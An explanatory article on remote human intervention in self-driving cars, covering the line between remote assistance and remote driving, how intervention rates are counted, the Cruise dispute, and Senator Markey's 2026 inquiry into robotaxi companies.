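# Remote human intervention in autonomous vehicles: intervention rates, operator-to-vehicle ratios, and comparison with in-car supervision

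## Who can step in when a car drives itself

In remote human intervention, a person outside a self-driving car helps it over a wireless link, usually from a desk in an operations centre. In-car supervision, the older arrangement, puts someone in the vehicle to watch the system drive and to take over or stop the car when something looks wrong. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, carries passengers in cars with an empty driver's seat and keeps remote staff on duty to respond to the cars' requests for guidance. Tesla sells a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road, and Mercedes-Benz is bringing out a similar one.

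Remote intervention and in-car supervision can each be measured as a rate, such as interventions per thousand miles. Whether it is fair to compare the two rates depends on what each person was doing when they stepped in, and therefore on how the driving was divided between person and machine.

### What the system does and where it stops

Engineers call the work of driving the *dynamic driving task*. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, includes in this task steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not strategic choices such as the destination. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task for a sustained time.

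An ADS may drive only within its *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system for traffic jams, had a narrow domain. Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* reports that American owners could switch it on only in daylight and clear weather, in heavy traffic on approved freeways in California and Nevada, below 40 miles per hour, and outside construction zones.

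When a trip cannot or should not continue, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. For example, a car reaches this condition if it pulls onto the hard shoulder after a camera fails. California's definition does not require the car to be clear of traffic, so the stopped car may block drivers behind it.

The usual scale for dividing the work comes from the standards body SAE International and runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation everywhere. Most of the argument about interventions concerns Levels 2 to 4, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road safety regulator, puts in plain terms:

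- At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the person is still the driver and must watch the road. A car that holds its lane and its distance on the motorway while the driver sits ready, eyes ahead, is at Level 2.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the person must be available to take over on request. With Drive Pilot engaged in a traffic jam, the driver could watch a video but could not take a nap.
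- At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver there. The everyday example is a Waymo ride, with the passenger in the back and nobody in front.

Level 3 systems are scarce at the moment. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to high costs, limited usefulness and trouble with a supplier. The company is still working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

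SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the roles that the design gives to the person and the system, regardless of what either does during a particular drive. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. Intervention counts depend on who or what actually catches a problem, which may not be the person or system responsible for catching it at that level.

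### The people

An *in-car supervisor* is anyone in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over or stop it. A *remote operator* is anyone who advises or drives the vehicle from elsewhere. Jobs vary a lot within each group. Some services also send people to the car.

| Person | Who notices the problem | Who starts the intervention | Who drives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner supervising a Level 2 system | Usually the owner | The owner, sometimes after a prompt from the system | The owner, in some cars with the system still on |
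| Test driver in the driver's seat | The test driver or the ADS | The test driver | The test driver |
| Safety monitor in the passenger seat | The monitor | The monitor | The system, until the car stops |
| Remote assistant | Usually the ADS | Usually the ADS, by sending a request | The ADS |
| Remote driver | The ADS or the remote driver | The ADS, by sending a request, or the remote driver | The remote driver |
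| Field staff | The ADS, remote staff or the passenger | Support staff, who send someone out | The field worker, from the driver's seat |

The owner's position is unusual because the most important interventions come with no warning from the car. During the test drive in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a Mercedes SUV failed to detect a car coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path, and the reviewer grabbed the wheel. The system could not have warned the reviewer first because it had not detected the other car.

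Stepping in does not always mean switching the system off, either. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* describes an hour in San Francisco traffic during which the reviewer intervened twice, once when the car misjudged the room for passing a stopped bus and once when it halted for a stop sign that did not exist. The system stayed engaged while the reviewer drove out of both situations, so the hour would count as two interventions but no switch-offs.

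A test driver does similar work for a company that is developing an ADS. California's rules require this person to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the system, and be able to take over at once. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, opened in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat instead, to intervene when needed, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. A monitor in that seat has no pedals, so in practice the useful intervention is to stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put its monitors behind the wheel. Klender, in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*, compared this to an Uber driver using Tesla's consumer software.

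Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a monitor aboard in January 2026. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, pointed out that the monitors had moved to chase cars, not to an operations centre. By August the fleet seemed to be running unsupervised, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

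A remote assistant gives information or advice while the vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, though experts still disagree about exactly where one role ends and the other begins. According to Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, either can step in when the vehicle sends a request or when an operator who is already monitoring sees the need. Waymo uses requests. The company wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond to questions from the ADS and do not watch vehicles continuously, and that the ADS can reject their advice.

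Field staff are the last resort and the least discussed. If a Waymo car cannot continue, the company sends its Roadside Assistance team. According to Waymo's help page for riders, the team arrives within a few minutes, unlocks the doors, and drives the passenger to the destination from the driver's seat. Sometimes the person who takes over does not work for the company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into the front seat of a Waymo car and, while in contact with the company, needed nearly a minute to disengage the system before driving the car into a parking garage. Because that episode involved both remote staff and a person at the wheel, it is not obvious whether to count it as a remote or an in-person intervention.

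### One blocked lane, three ways past it

An automated car might be driving in the right-hand lane of a city street with two lanes in the same direction, and approach a point where a road crew has closed its lane. If a passing van has knocked several cones out of line, it is hard to tell from a distance which lane is open.

If the car has a Level 2 system, its owner is at the wheel, sees the cones, notices that the car is neither slowing nor moving over, and steers into the open lane. This is a *takeover*, in which the in-car supervisor takes control from the system. After passing the works, the owner hands control back, which can take longer than the other steps. In the Engadget test, 10 to 20 seconds often passed after an override before the reviewer could let go of the wheel again. The car may never have to stop, and nobody outside it needs to know what happened. A test driver would do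 much the same. With Drive Pilot, the system would have had to alert the driver, who might have been watching a film, because roadworks lay outside its domain.

With no one in the front seats, the car has to send for help. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to lay out, step by step, what happens when an automated vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve. Four of them worked through remote assistance and five through remote driving. (The paper uses "teleoperation" for both.)

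Their steps for remote assistance, applied to the cones, are as follows. The car sends a *request*, a call for help to the remote operators, and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which here means stopping safely short of the works. An operator receives the request, connects to the car and assesses the scene to work out what is wrong. The operator then sets waypoints through the open lane and confirms the path. The car follows the path, doing its own steering and braking, while the operator watches. Once the software has checked that the car is back on its original course, the car returns to normal driving and the connection closes.

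Waymo's remote agents may only need to answer a question. *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones, where the car sends a request to confirm which lane is closed. The agent can watch live video from the exterior cameras, rewind the footage, and view a 3D picture of what the system has detected. In harder cases, the agent asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path. The software weighs the agent's input against its own sensor data and keeps control of the car throughout. It also keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of such situations without assistance. A request can therefore go unused if the road clears before the agent answers.

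Remote driving starts in the same way, with a notification and a car that has brought itself to a safe state. In the process that the experts described to Wolf and Diermeyer, the operator then takes over, picks one of the vehicle's control methods, and sends a stream of driving commands. In our street example, the operator steers out around the cones, along the open lane and back in. The car carries out the commands, monitors them, and may intervene if something goes wrong. Past the roadworks, the operator brings the car into a safe state again and requests self-driving. The software checks its confidence and approves the change, and the operator keeps watching the car until they disconnect.

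Real roadworks can be messier. In May 2021 Autoblog (2021) described a video in which a Waymo van with a passenger aboard got stuck at a coned-off lane. The van backed up and blocked the road, and stayed there even after workers had removed the cones. It set off again, stopped a few blocks later, and pulled away just as a Roadside Assistance worker reached it. When it stopped once more, the worker got into the driver's seat and finished the trip. Waymo said in a statement printed by Vice that the van had requested remote help and that the remote team had given it incorrect guidance. The remote intervention made the problem worse, and the incident could be counted as one intervention or several, since it also involved more than one call to the roadside team and a manual drive.

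### Why people want a single number

People deciding whether to license, invest in or use a robotaxi service would rather not read about such incidents one by one.

A single figure is appealing partly because it seems to measure how autonomous a service is. SAE's scale cannot do this, since a car that needs advice every mile and one that needs it every thousand miles may both have been built to Level 4. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, and in the report that followed, his office raised questions about the "true level of autonomy" the industry has reached.

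Safety is the other public concern. Companies promise to end the deaths that human error causes, and Senator Edward J. Markey argued in a statement from his office that they should then be honest about how much they rely on human help. An intervention rate can be a misleading measure of that reliance if it counts a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a collision the same as an agent who tells a stationary car which lane is shut.

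Companies also have to pay the operators. One expert Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed said remote operation makes financial sense only if operators fill their waiting time with other tasks, and another said the best ratio of operators to vehicles is an open research question. The number of operators a service needs depends on how often its cars request help and how long each request takes to handle.

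Outsiders cannot yet work out how often remote assistants step in. All seven companies answered Senator Markey's letters, but he said none of them disclosed this figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

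## The line between remote assistance and remote driving

Even if the companies had given Senator Markey their figures, he would have needed to know what kind of help each company had counted. Telling a waiting car which lane is closed and steering it through the gap are both remote interventions, but only the second is driving. Most attempts to separate the two start from a pair of definitions in SAE International's 2021 taxonomy, J3016.

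### The definitions in J3016

J3016, as quoted by Shi and colleagues, describes remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remotely located human to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback when the system fails or leaves its domain. The listed examples are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

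"Event-driven" means something has to happen before the remote assistant acts. A person who watches a car but sends it nothing has not assisted it. The event doesn't have to be a request from the car.

Companies rely on the phrase "information or advice" more than any other, and it describes help that leaves the decision with the car. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of the seven replies to Senator Markey, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

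The clause about purpose doesn't cover everything remote staff do. McNamara, who replied for Waymo, wrote that its cars send requests for context even when they could confidently proceed, and that some requests are only to check whether a cabin is clean or occupied. On a strict reading, answering either kind of request is not remote assistance. An order to stop is also hard to fit under the clause, because it interrupts the trip.

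The definition of remote driving covers "part or all" of the dynamic driving task, so someone who works only the brake is a remote driver. The task also includes recognising objects and planning manoeuvres, so an assistant who identifies an object or picks a path is arguably doing part of it. However, remote driving must also be "real-time", and this person's work counts as assistance because the car can wait for the answer. J3016 sets no threshold in seconds for real-time help, so it is debatable how to classify quick answers to a car that is still moving.

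J3016 allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as the person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. For example, an engineer steering from the back seat with a joystick would count as a remote driver. Other documents, including a 2024 guide from the British Standards Institution, put the remote driver outside the vehicle.

### Following the input through the software

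Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes, universities and industry, proposed a different test in June 2026. They set aside how the help looks from the operator's desk and ask what the vehicle's software does with it. Their model divides that software into three stages:

- *Sense*: the software works out where the car is, identifies what is around it, and predicts how other road users will move.
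- *Plan*: it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, finds a collision-free path for that action, and sets the speed along the path.
- *Act*: a control module turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

An operator gives remote assistance when their input enters only at the sense or plan stage, and drives the vehicle remotely when that input goes to the controllers or actuators at the act stage.

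*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated scenario in which a car stops because a puddle is reflecting the surrounding buildings and the software cannot determine whether it may continue. An operator who identifies the puddle helps at the sense stage by correcting the car's picture of the road. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) gives an example of help at the plan stage, in which a tree branch lies across the route and the operator responds with the command "Bypass from Left". The car still has to find the path and follow it. If the operator used a steering wheel to turn the car's front wheels directly, the intervention would be at the act stage.

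Whether a remote operator is assisting or driving depends on how the software uses the operator's input, not on the equipment. Shi and colleagues imagine an operator with a steering wheel and pedals helping a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The operator "drives" straight over the shadow, but the software uses this input only as evidence that the road is clear. The car then drives itself across, so the operator has only assisted. By the same logic, a mouse click can count as driving if the software passes it directly to the car's controls.

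This test is more precise than J3016's because an engineer could look up the answer, though an outsider usually cannot. Two companies could give their staff identical buttons, yet one could be providing remote assistance and the other remote driving because of differences in their unpublished code. The test also works best on software with separable stages, but some developers now train a single network to turn camera images into driving commands.

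Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, add a third category called "remote intervention". They use the term more narrowly than its everyday sense of any human input from outside the vehicle. It covers direct influence on a vehicle's "movement, status or conspicuity" that is neither advice nor sustained driving: releasing a car to start its trip, ordering a safe stop, switching the ADS off, or sounding the horn.

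The separate category for stop orders exists because a stop order overrides the system, unlike advice, but the operator does not steer. Shi and colleagues do not use this category, and they give an operator who notices a defect and deactivates the vehicle as an example of remote assistance. The same stop order can therefore be counted in two different categories, depending on the scheme used.

### The line in law

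California used to have one legal role, the "remote operator", who monitored the vehicle from outside the driver's seat and might also be able to drive it. That definition appears among the deletions in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from January 2026. The rules adopted in April split the role in two.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a remote driver almost word for word as J3016 does. Under the order, a remote assistant gives the same kind of advice as in J3016, but can also supply "revised goals and/or tasks" and alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The definition expressly excludes remote driving. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department rewrote both definitions to match J3016 after the industry complained that the department's proposals did not fit industry standards.

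California's definition of remote assistance differs from J3016's in that it omits "event-driven" and includes the alert to stop. Elsewhere, the rules require every remote assistant to be able to immobilise the car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, where it stays and performs no automated functions. At least one of these powers is hard to describe as advice.

Remote drivers must meet stricter requirements than remote assistants, so a company can hire staff much more easily if it can describe them as assistants. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. A remote driver also needs a state permit and must have held a licence for the previous three years. A person cannot get the permit if they have had more than one point for traffic violations or an at-fault injury crash in that period, or a drink-driving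 or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also keep to limits on working hours.

Germany legislated for remote assistance before remote driving. In 2021 it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service, each under a *technical supervisor*. When the vehicle reaches a limit, or could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition and notify the supervisor. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and can reject one that would endanger someone.

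Shi and colleagues classify this supervisor as a remote assistant because the supervisor's input never reaches the act stage. The supervisor may also deactivate the vehicle, and after a minimal risk manoeuvre must investigate and document what triggered it before the vehicle moves on. Schrank and colleagues note that German law does not allow the supervisor's interventions to be time-critical, a limit that J3016 lacks. To meet the law's requirements for the role, they recruited only people with engineering or technician qualifications for their study, whereas California requires a driving licence and training.

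When Schrank and colleagues wrote, remote assistance was the only form of remote operation allowed on German public roads. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has also permitted remote driving for a five-year trial period.

Britain has not yet settled its rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a framework, but almost all of its provisions depend on secondary legislation, according to SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026). The government's call for evidence, which closed in March 2026, covered the responsibilities and training of remote operators, among other topics, according to Shoosmiths' *Steering the future*. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for having regulations in place.

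Two documents offer hints of where Britain might draw the line. *Analysis of the Issues Paper* (2023), a review of responses on remote driving, lists an "Entity for Remote Driving Operation" separately from an "authorised self-driving entity", so a firm that drives cars from a distance would have its own legal label. But a 2024 paper by Britain, Germany and Finland for a United Nations road safety forum used "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance.

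### What the companies allow

In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme within SAE's family of organisations, published a best practice on remote assistance. Interiano wrote that Aurora led the work on the document's definitions because it wanted guidance that separated remote assistance from remote control. Under the best practice, a remote assistant may give information or advice but may not perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task, and the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

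The table shows what the seven companies told Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The last column is an inference, made by applying the test from Shi and colleagues to the companies' own descriptions.

| Company | What remote operators may do | Stage the input seems to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck asks | Sense or plan |
| May Mobility | Approve a driving choice the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | Plan |
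| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path; in unusual scenes, direct it to move or stop | Plan |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Sense or plan |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Sense or plan |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder | Sense or plan; unclear for the prompt |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way; as a last resort, drive it | Plan; act for direct control; unclear for the nudge |

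Approving a plan is the easiest case to classify. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, it stops, describes the situation and proposes what to do. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage. Because the car produces or at least checks the plan and then does the driving, this is assistance under every definition above. However, DuPuis, who replied for May Mobility, wrote that the choices its agents approve may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". In such cases the agent is granting an exception, without which the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

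Drawing a path for the vehicle is closer to remote driving. Zoox's remote operators, which the company calls tacticians, can suggest a path to the robotaxi, and the system then determines whether and how to follow it. The more detailed the path, the less the software has to work out, until little remains except the speed and whether to stop for an obstacle. This is still better classified as assistance, because the car controls its own motion along the path and reacts to whatever it encounters, which are the parts of driving that have to happen in real time. A critic could nonetheless fairly say that the tactician has done part of the driving task.

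McNamara described a Waymo tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road without getting fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. When McNamara wrote, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. In the same answer, McNamara stated that Waymo has nobody who can start driving a car remotely.

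A steering angle and a speed together determine where a car goes. At low speed, a car with its front wheels held at a fixed angle follows a circle with a radius of roughly the wheelbase divided by the tangent of that angle. Once the angle, speed and distance are fixed, the software has no path left to plan and can only stop early or not start at all. If the prompt enters Waymo's planner as a proposed short arc, which the system checks against its sensors and then drives, Shi and colleagues would call it assistance. If the prompt sets the wheels and the motor directly, it is remote driving, however slow. McNamara's description does not make clear which of these happens, though fixed steering angles sound more like control settings than advice.

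An outside audit supports Waymo's general position. According to McNamara, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme in 2025, spent several days at one of its sites, and examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC best practice. The audit is useful evidence about the everyday work, but this account of it comes from Waymo, and the industry wrote the standard itself. McNamara did not say whether the auditors considered the 2 mph tool.

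Tesla's direct control is remote driving under any of these definitions. Steakley, who replied for Tesla, wrote that operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" after exhausting every other option, for example to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it. Operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph, though elsewhere in the reply Steakley wrote that direct input starts only from a standstill. These limits should make a crash less severe, but they don't change the classification, because none of the definitions sets a minimum speed.

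Tesla's operators can also "nudge" a car a short distance forward or backward at low speed. Steakley listed this among discrete commands such as unlocking the doors or rebooting the system, separately from direct control. The nudge raises the same question as Waymo's prompt, and the answer again depends on code that outsiders cannot see.

### When the advice is wrong

All the companies except Tesla base much of their case on the car's ability to reject bad advice, though a Tesla operator also gets direct access only if the software grants it. Waymo has at least shown an example, a 2024 video in which the car delays taking a path suggested by an assistant because a cyclist is about to ride into it. McNamara added that Waymo tests every software release to check whether the car refuses unsafe paths.

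This protection works only against errors that the car can detect. The sensors can expose the mistake if an assistant draws a path through a parked van, but if an assistant wrongly answers that a lane is open, the car may be unable to check the answer, since it asked because it could not determine this itself. Incorrect guidance made matters worse for the Waymo van stuck at the cones in 2021.

Shi and colleagues identify a more serious version of the problem, in which an assistant's advice can weaken the collision avoidance meant to guard against bad advice. If a car has stopped for an object and the assistant tells it that the area is drivable, the car may ignore the object even though it had detected it correctly. They conclude that an assistant who sends a car outside its operational design domain in this way must keep watching it, but they consider watching optional inside the domain.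 Waymo's assistants normally return to a common pool within seconds, which fits this scheme only if their advice keeps the car within conditions it can handle alone.

The companies have a good argument that a remote assistant whose advice the car nearly always follows is still not driving. A passenger who reads out directions is not driving either, even if the driver obeys every one. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake without waiting for the assistant.

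However, several of the companies describe their software as "always in control", which claims more than that. Tener and Lanir's operator screen shows who controls the vehicle at each moment, and it reads "Remote Assistant" whenever a person is directing the car with commands such as "Bypass from Left". They designed it this way because people and software take turns controlling the car's movements in this kind of work. Motional described much the same division of labour to Senator Markey but said that control never leaves the ADS. The accounts differ because Tener and Lanir treat choosing the manoeuvre as control, while Motional treats carrying it out as control.

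A high acceptance rate would not resolve this, because a car should usually accept good advice. Data on how often assistants give bad advice and how often the car rejects it would be more informative. None of the seven companies told the senator how often its cars reject a suggestion.

### How the line changes a count

A company's count of remote interventions depends heavily on whether it includes remote assistance or only remote driving. By McNamara's account, Waymo could accurately report zero instances of remote driving across a fleet that covers more than 4 million miles a week, even while its remote assistants answered requests around the clock. A reader who took that zero to mean the cars needed no human help would be misled.

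A remote assistant's answer is a single event, whereas a remote driver sends commands continuously throughout a session. Remote driving more closely resembles a takeover by someone in the car, because in both cases a person directly controls the steering and braking.

In California, the line between remote assistance and remote driving now affects official statistics. The state's new reporting rules cover "vehicle immobilizations", according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue counts as immobilised if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The stop does not count if a remote assistant gets the car moving again by suggesting a path. Whether a tool like Waymo's prompt is classed as assistance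 or driving could therefore decide whether a car stranded at the edge of a freeway enters the state's data, unless the car needed retrieving from the shoulder anyway.

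## What counts as one remote intervention

When an automated car meets a blocked street, it may ask for remote help, reject the answer, ask again, and then wait with its hazard lights on until someone arrives to drive it away. One company might log this as a single event and another as four or five. California's new immobilisation reports would cover only the end of this sequence. An intervention rate means little unless the company publishing it explains which events it counted.

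### Five countable events

At least five kinds of events could count as a remote intervention. This table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that drives 100,000 miles in a month and keeps a full log.

| Event | Count in 100,000 miles | Miles per event | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car sends a request | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| An operator's answer reaches the car | 3,000 | 33 | 30 |
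| The answer changes the car's plan | 1,200 | 83 | 12 |
| An operator moves the car remotely | 20 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Field staff recover the car | 5 | 20,000 | 0.05 |

In the same month, this fleet's cars call for help every 10 miles, and staff have to go out and recover a car once every 20,000 miles. A critic could truthfully cite the first figure, and the owner could truthfully cite the second, which looks 2,000 times better.

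Requests are the easiest event to count, because the car's software sends them and can record the time of each one. However, the total depends heavily on how readily the software sends requests. Waymo's total would include even its cabin checks. If engineers set the cars to send requests earlier, the count goes up even though the cars drive as well as before. The total also depends on whether a car stuck behind a delivery lorry for ten minutes keeps one request open or sends a new one every minute. A request is also not an intervention in itself, because no human input has reached the car.

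In the invented log, 7,000 requests lapse before an operator answers, perhaps because the lorry moves off or the software finds a way round it. Operators answer the other 3,000, which are remote interventions in the ordinary sense. The company must also decide whether to count a request if the operator opens it and sees through the cameras that the car has already driven on. The invented log leaves such cases out, but a company that counts every request its staff open would include them.

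An engineer has to compare the software's plan before an answer with what it did afterwards to find out whether the answer changed the plan. In the log, 1,800 answers did not change the plan. Some were about the cabin, some were suggestions that the car rejected, and the rest confirmed the existing plan.

Confirmations are hard to classify. If a Motional car stops, proposes a plan and gets an agent's approval, the plan does not change, but the car might not have moved without the approval. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars also stopped at some junctions with dark traffic signals, requested confirmation that it was safe to cross and waited for the answer. A "yes" let the car go without changing its plan. Counting only changed plans would therefore miss some help that the cars needed, so a careful log would separately record answers that released a waiting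 car.

Remote movement means that someone outside the car makes it move, either by driving it or by ordering a short move. It includes Tesla's direct control, Tesla's "nudge" and Waymo's 2 mph prompt, whether the last two turn out to be assistance or driving. Waymo's count under this definition would still have been zero in February 2026.

Some remote interventions begin without a request from the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a July 2025 crash in Austin that followed a request for help from the safety monitor aboard. A remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over the kerb and into a metal fence. A log of only the cars' own requests would omit this intervention, as well as any in which an operator noticed a fault unprompted and ordered a car to stop.

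A field recovery is not strictly remote, because the person who moves the car is sitting in it. It is still worth logging with the other interventions, because failed remote help often leads to one. Wempe, replying to Senator Markey for Motional, wrote that the company may send nearby staff if it cannot resolve a situation remotely.

The number of recoveries also depends on what remote operators are allowed to do. Tesla's direct control, for example, can avoid the need to send someone to the car. Suppose the invented fleet banned remote movement and sent someone to all 20 of those cars instead. If none of them was already among the five recoveries, the total would rise to 25, or one every 4,000 miles. The recovery rate would look five times worse even though the software and streets were the same.

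A car that goes through all five stages appears in every row, so the sum of the rows, 14,225, is not a meaningful total.

### The Cruise dispute

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors and since closed, had to explain its remote intervention numbers publicly in November 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Cruise had by then recalled and grounded its nearly 1,000 cars nationwide and hired a law firm to examine its response to an incident involving a pedestrian.

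The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had to "do something to remotely control a car" after the car signalled a problem, and that this happened once every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the newspaper's figure was the rate at which cars requested help, not the rate at which they received it. He offered a different measure, quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, saying that the cars were under remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. He added that this was already low enough that reducing it much further would not save much, especially as it was useful to have people review some situations.

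Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. The car often opened the session before it was clear that it would need help, for example when construction blocked its path or when it could not identify an object. Testo said the advisers gave the car information to help it find its way but did not control it.

Cruise's two figures are reasonably consistent. Assuming an average speed of 12 mph, a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes. Between 2% and 4% of that is roughly 24 seconds to a minute, a plausible length for a session in which someone looks at a blocked lane and picks a way past it. If sessions were timed from the car's request, some of that time was spent waiting for a response.

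Cruise did not explain why its range of four to five miles was narrower than the newspaper's, which started at 2.5. The two ranges may cover different periods or streets, or use different definitions of a session. Cruise had disclosed roughly what the top row of the invented log records, plus a share of time, which the log does not include. It did not say how many requests a person answered or how many answers changed a car's plan, so a person might have been changing a car's route every six miles or every sixty. Sceptics reasonably asked at the time why Vogt would keep the rate of actual help private if it was much better than the rate of requests.

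Later coverage did not always distinguish requests for help from help given. Michigan Public's year-end review said the Times had found that remote workers "had to intervene to control" the cars every 2.5 to five miles. Vogt had disputed that the figure counted interventions, and Testo had denied that the advisers controlled anything.

Vogt's figure of 2–4% for each car is compatible with Gizmodo's statement that the assistance centre was helping "pretty much all the time". With 300 cars on the road, 2–4% means that 6 to 12 of them are in a session at any moment. The staff would rarely be idle, even though a passenger could finish a short ride without a session.

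In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody could judge Cruise's figures without knowing what its remote operators did and why. He allowed that Cruise might be very careful and that its interventions might be for minor things, but he doubted this. Almost none of Cruise's competitors had disclosed anything about their remote operators either. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, told Marcus that remote operators could be the "dark secret" of all self-driving.

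### What the Senate inquiry asked

Two years later, Senator Markey asked a more precise question in letters to seven companies dated 3 February 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked each company how often remote assistance sessions were "invoked", for example per vehicle-mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions human input altered the vehicle's driving plan.

The letters did not define a session, and not all companies use the word the same way. At Cruise, the car could open a session. At Aurora, according to Interiano, recording of a session starts when a specialist opens the assistance software, so a request that nobody looked at would presumably not count.

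The senator's question asked for both the number of sessions and the share that changed the car's plan, and multiplying the two corrects for differences in how companies define a session. The invented log has 10,000 sessions with 12% changing the plan if a session means a request, or 3,000 with 40% if it means an answer, which gives 1,200 changed plans either way. A company could therefore have used its own definition and still given the senator a usable figure, as long as it answered both parts. That figure would have left out the confirmations that released a waiting car, and the question did not ask how often operators moved cars remotely or how often field staff recovered them.

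A footnote in the letters shows why such definitions matter. In 2021 an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly told Reuters of having to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements to California for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the explanation for the discrepancy unclear and questioned whether the published data were accurate. It is quite possible that both numbers are right but cover different kinds of events, though checking this would require the operator's log. California's reports covered only certain events in test cars in that state, while an operator's day might consist mostly of answering questions.

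### What the companies answered

None of the seven companies gave an intervention rate. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff followed up in March, and several companies gave figures for the delay on their wireless links, but none gave an intervention rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Steakley, writing for Tesla, skipped the question about frequency, going from 1(b) straight to 1(d), and said at the end of the letter that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures, and offered a private briefing on operational details. Zoox and Motional gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

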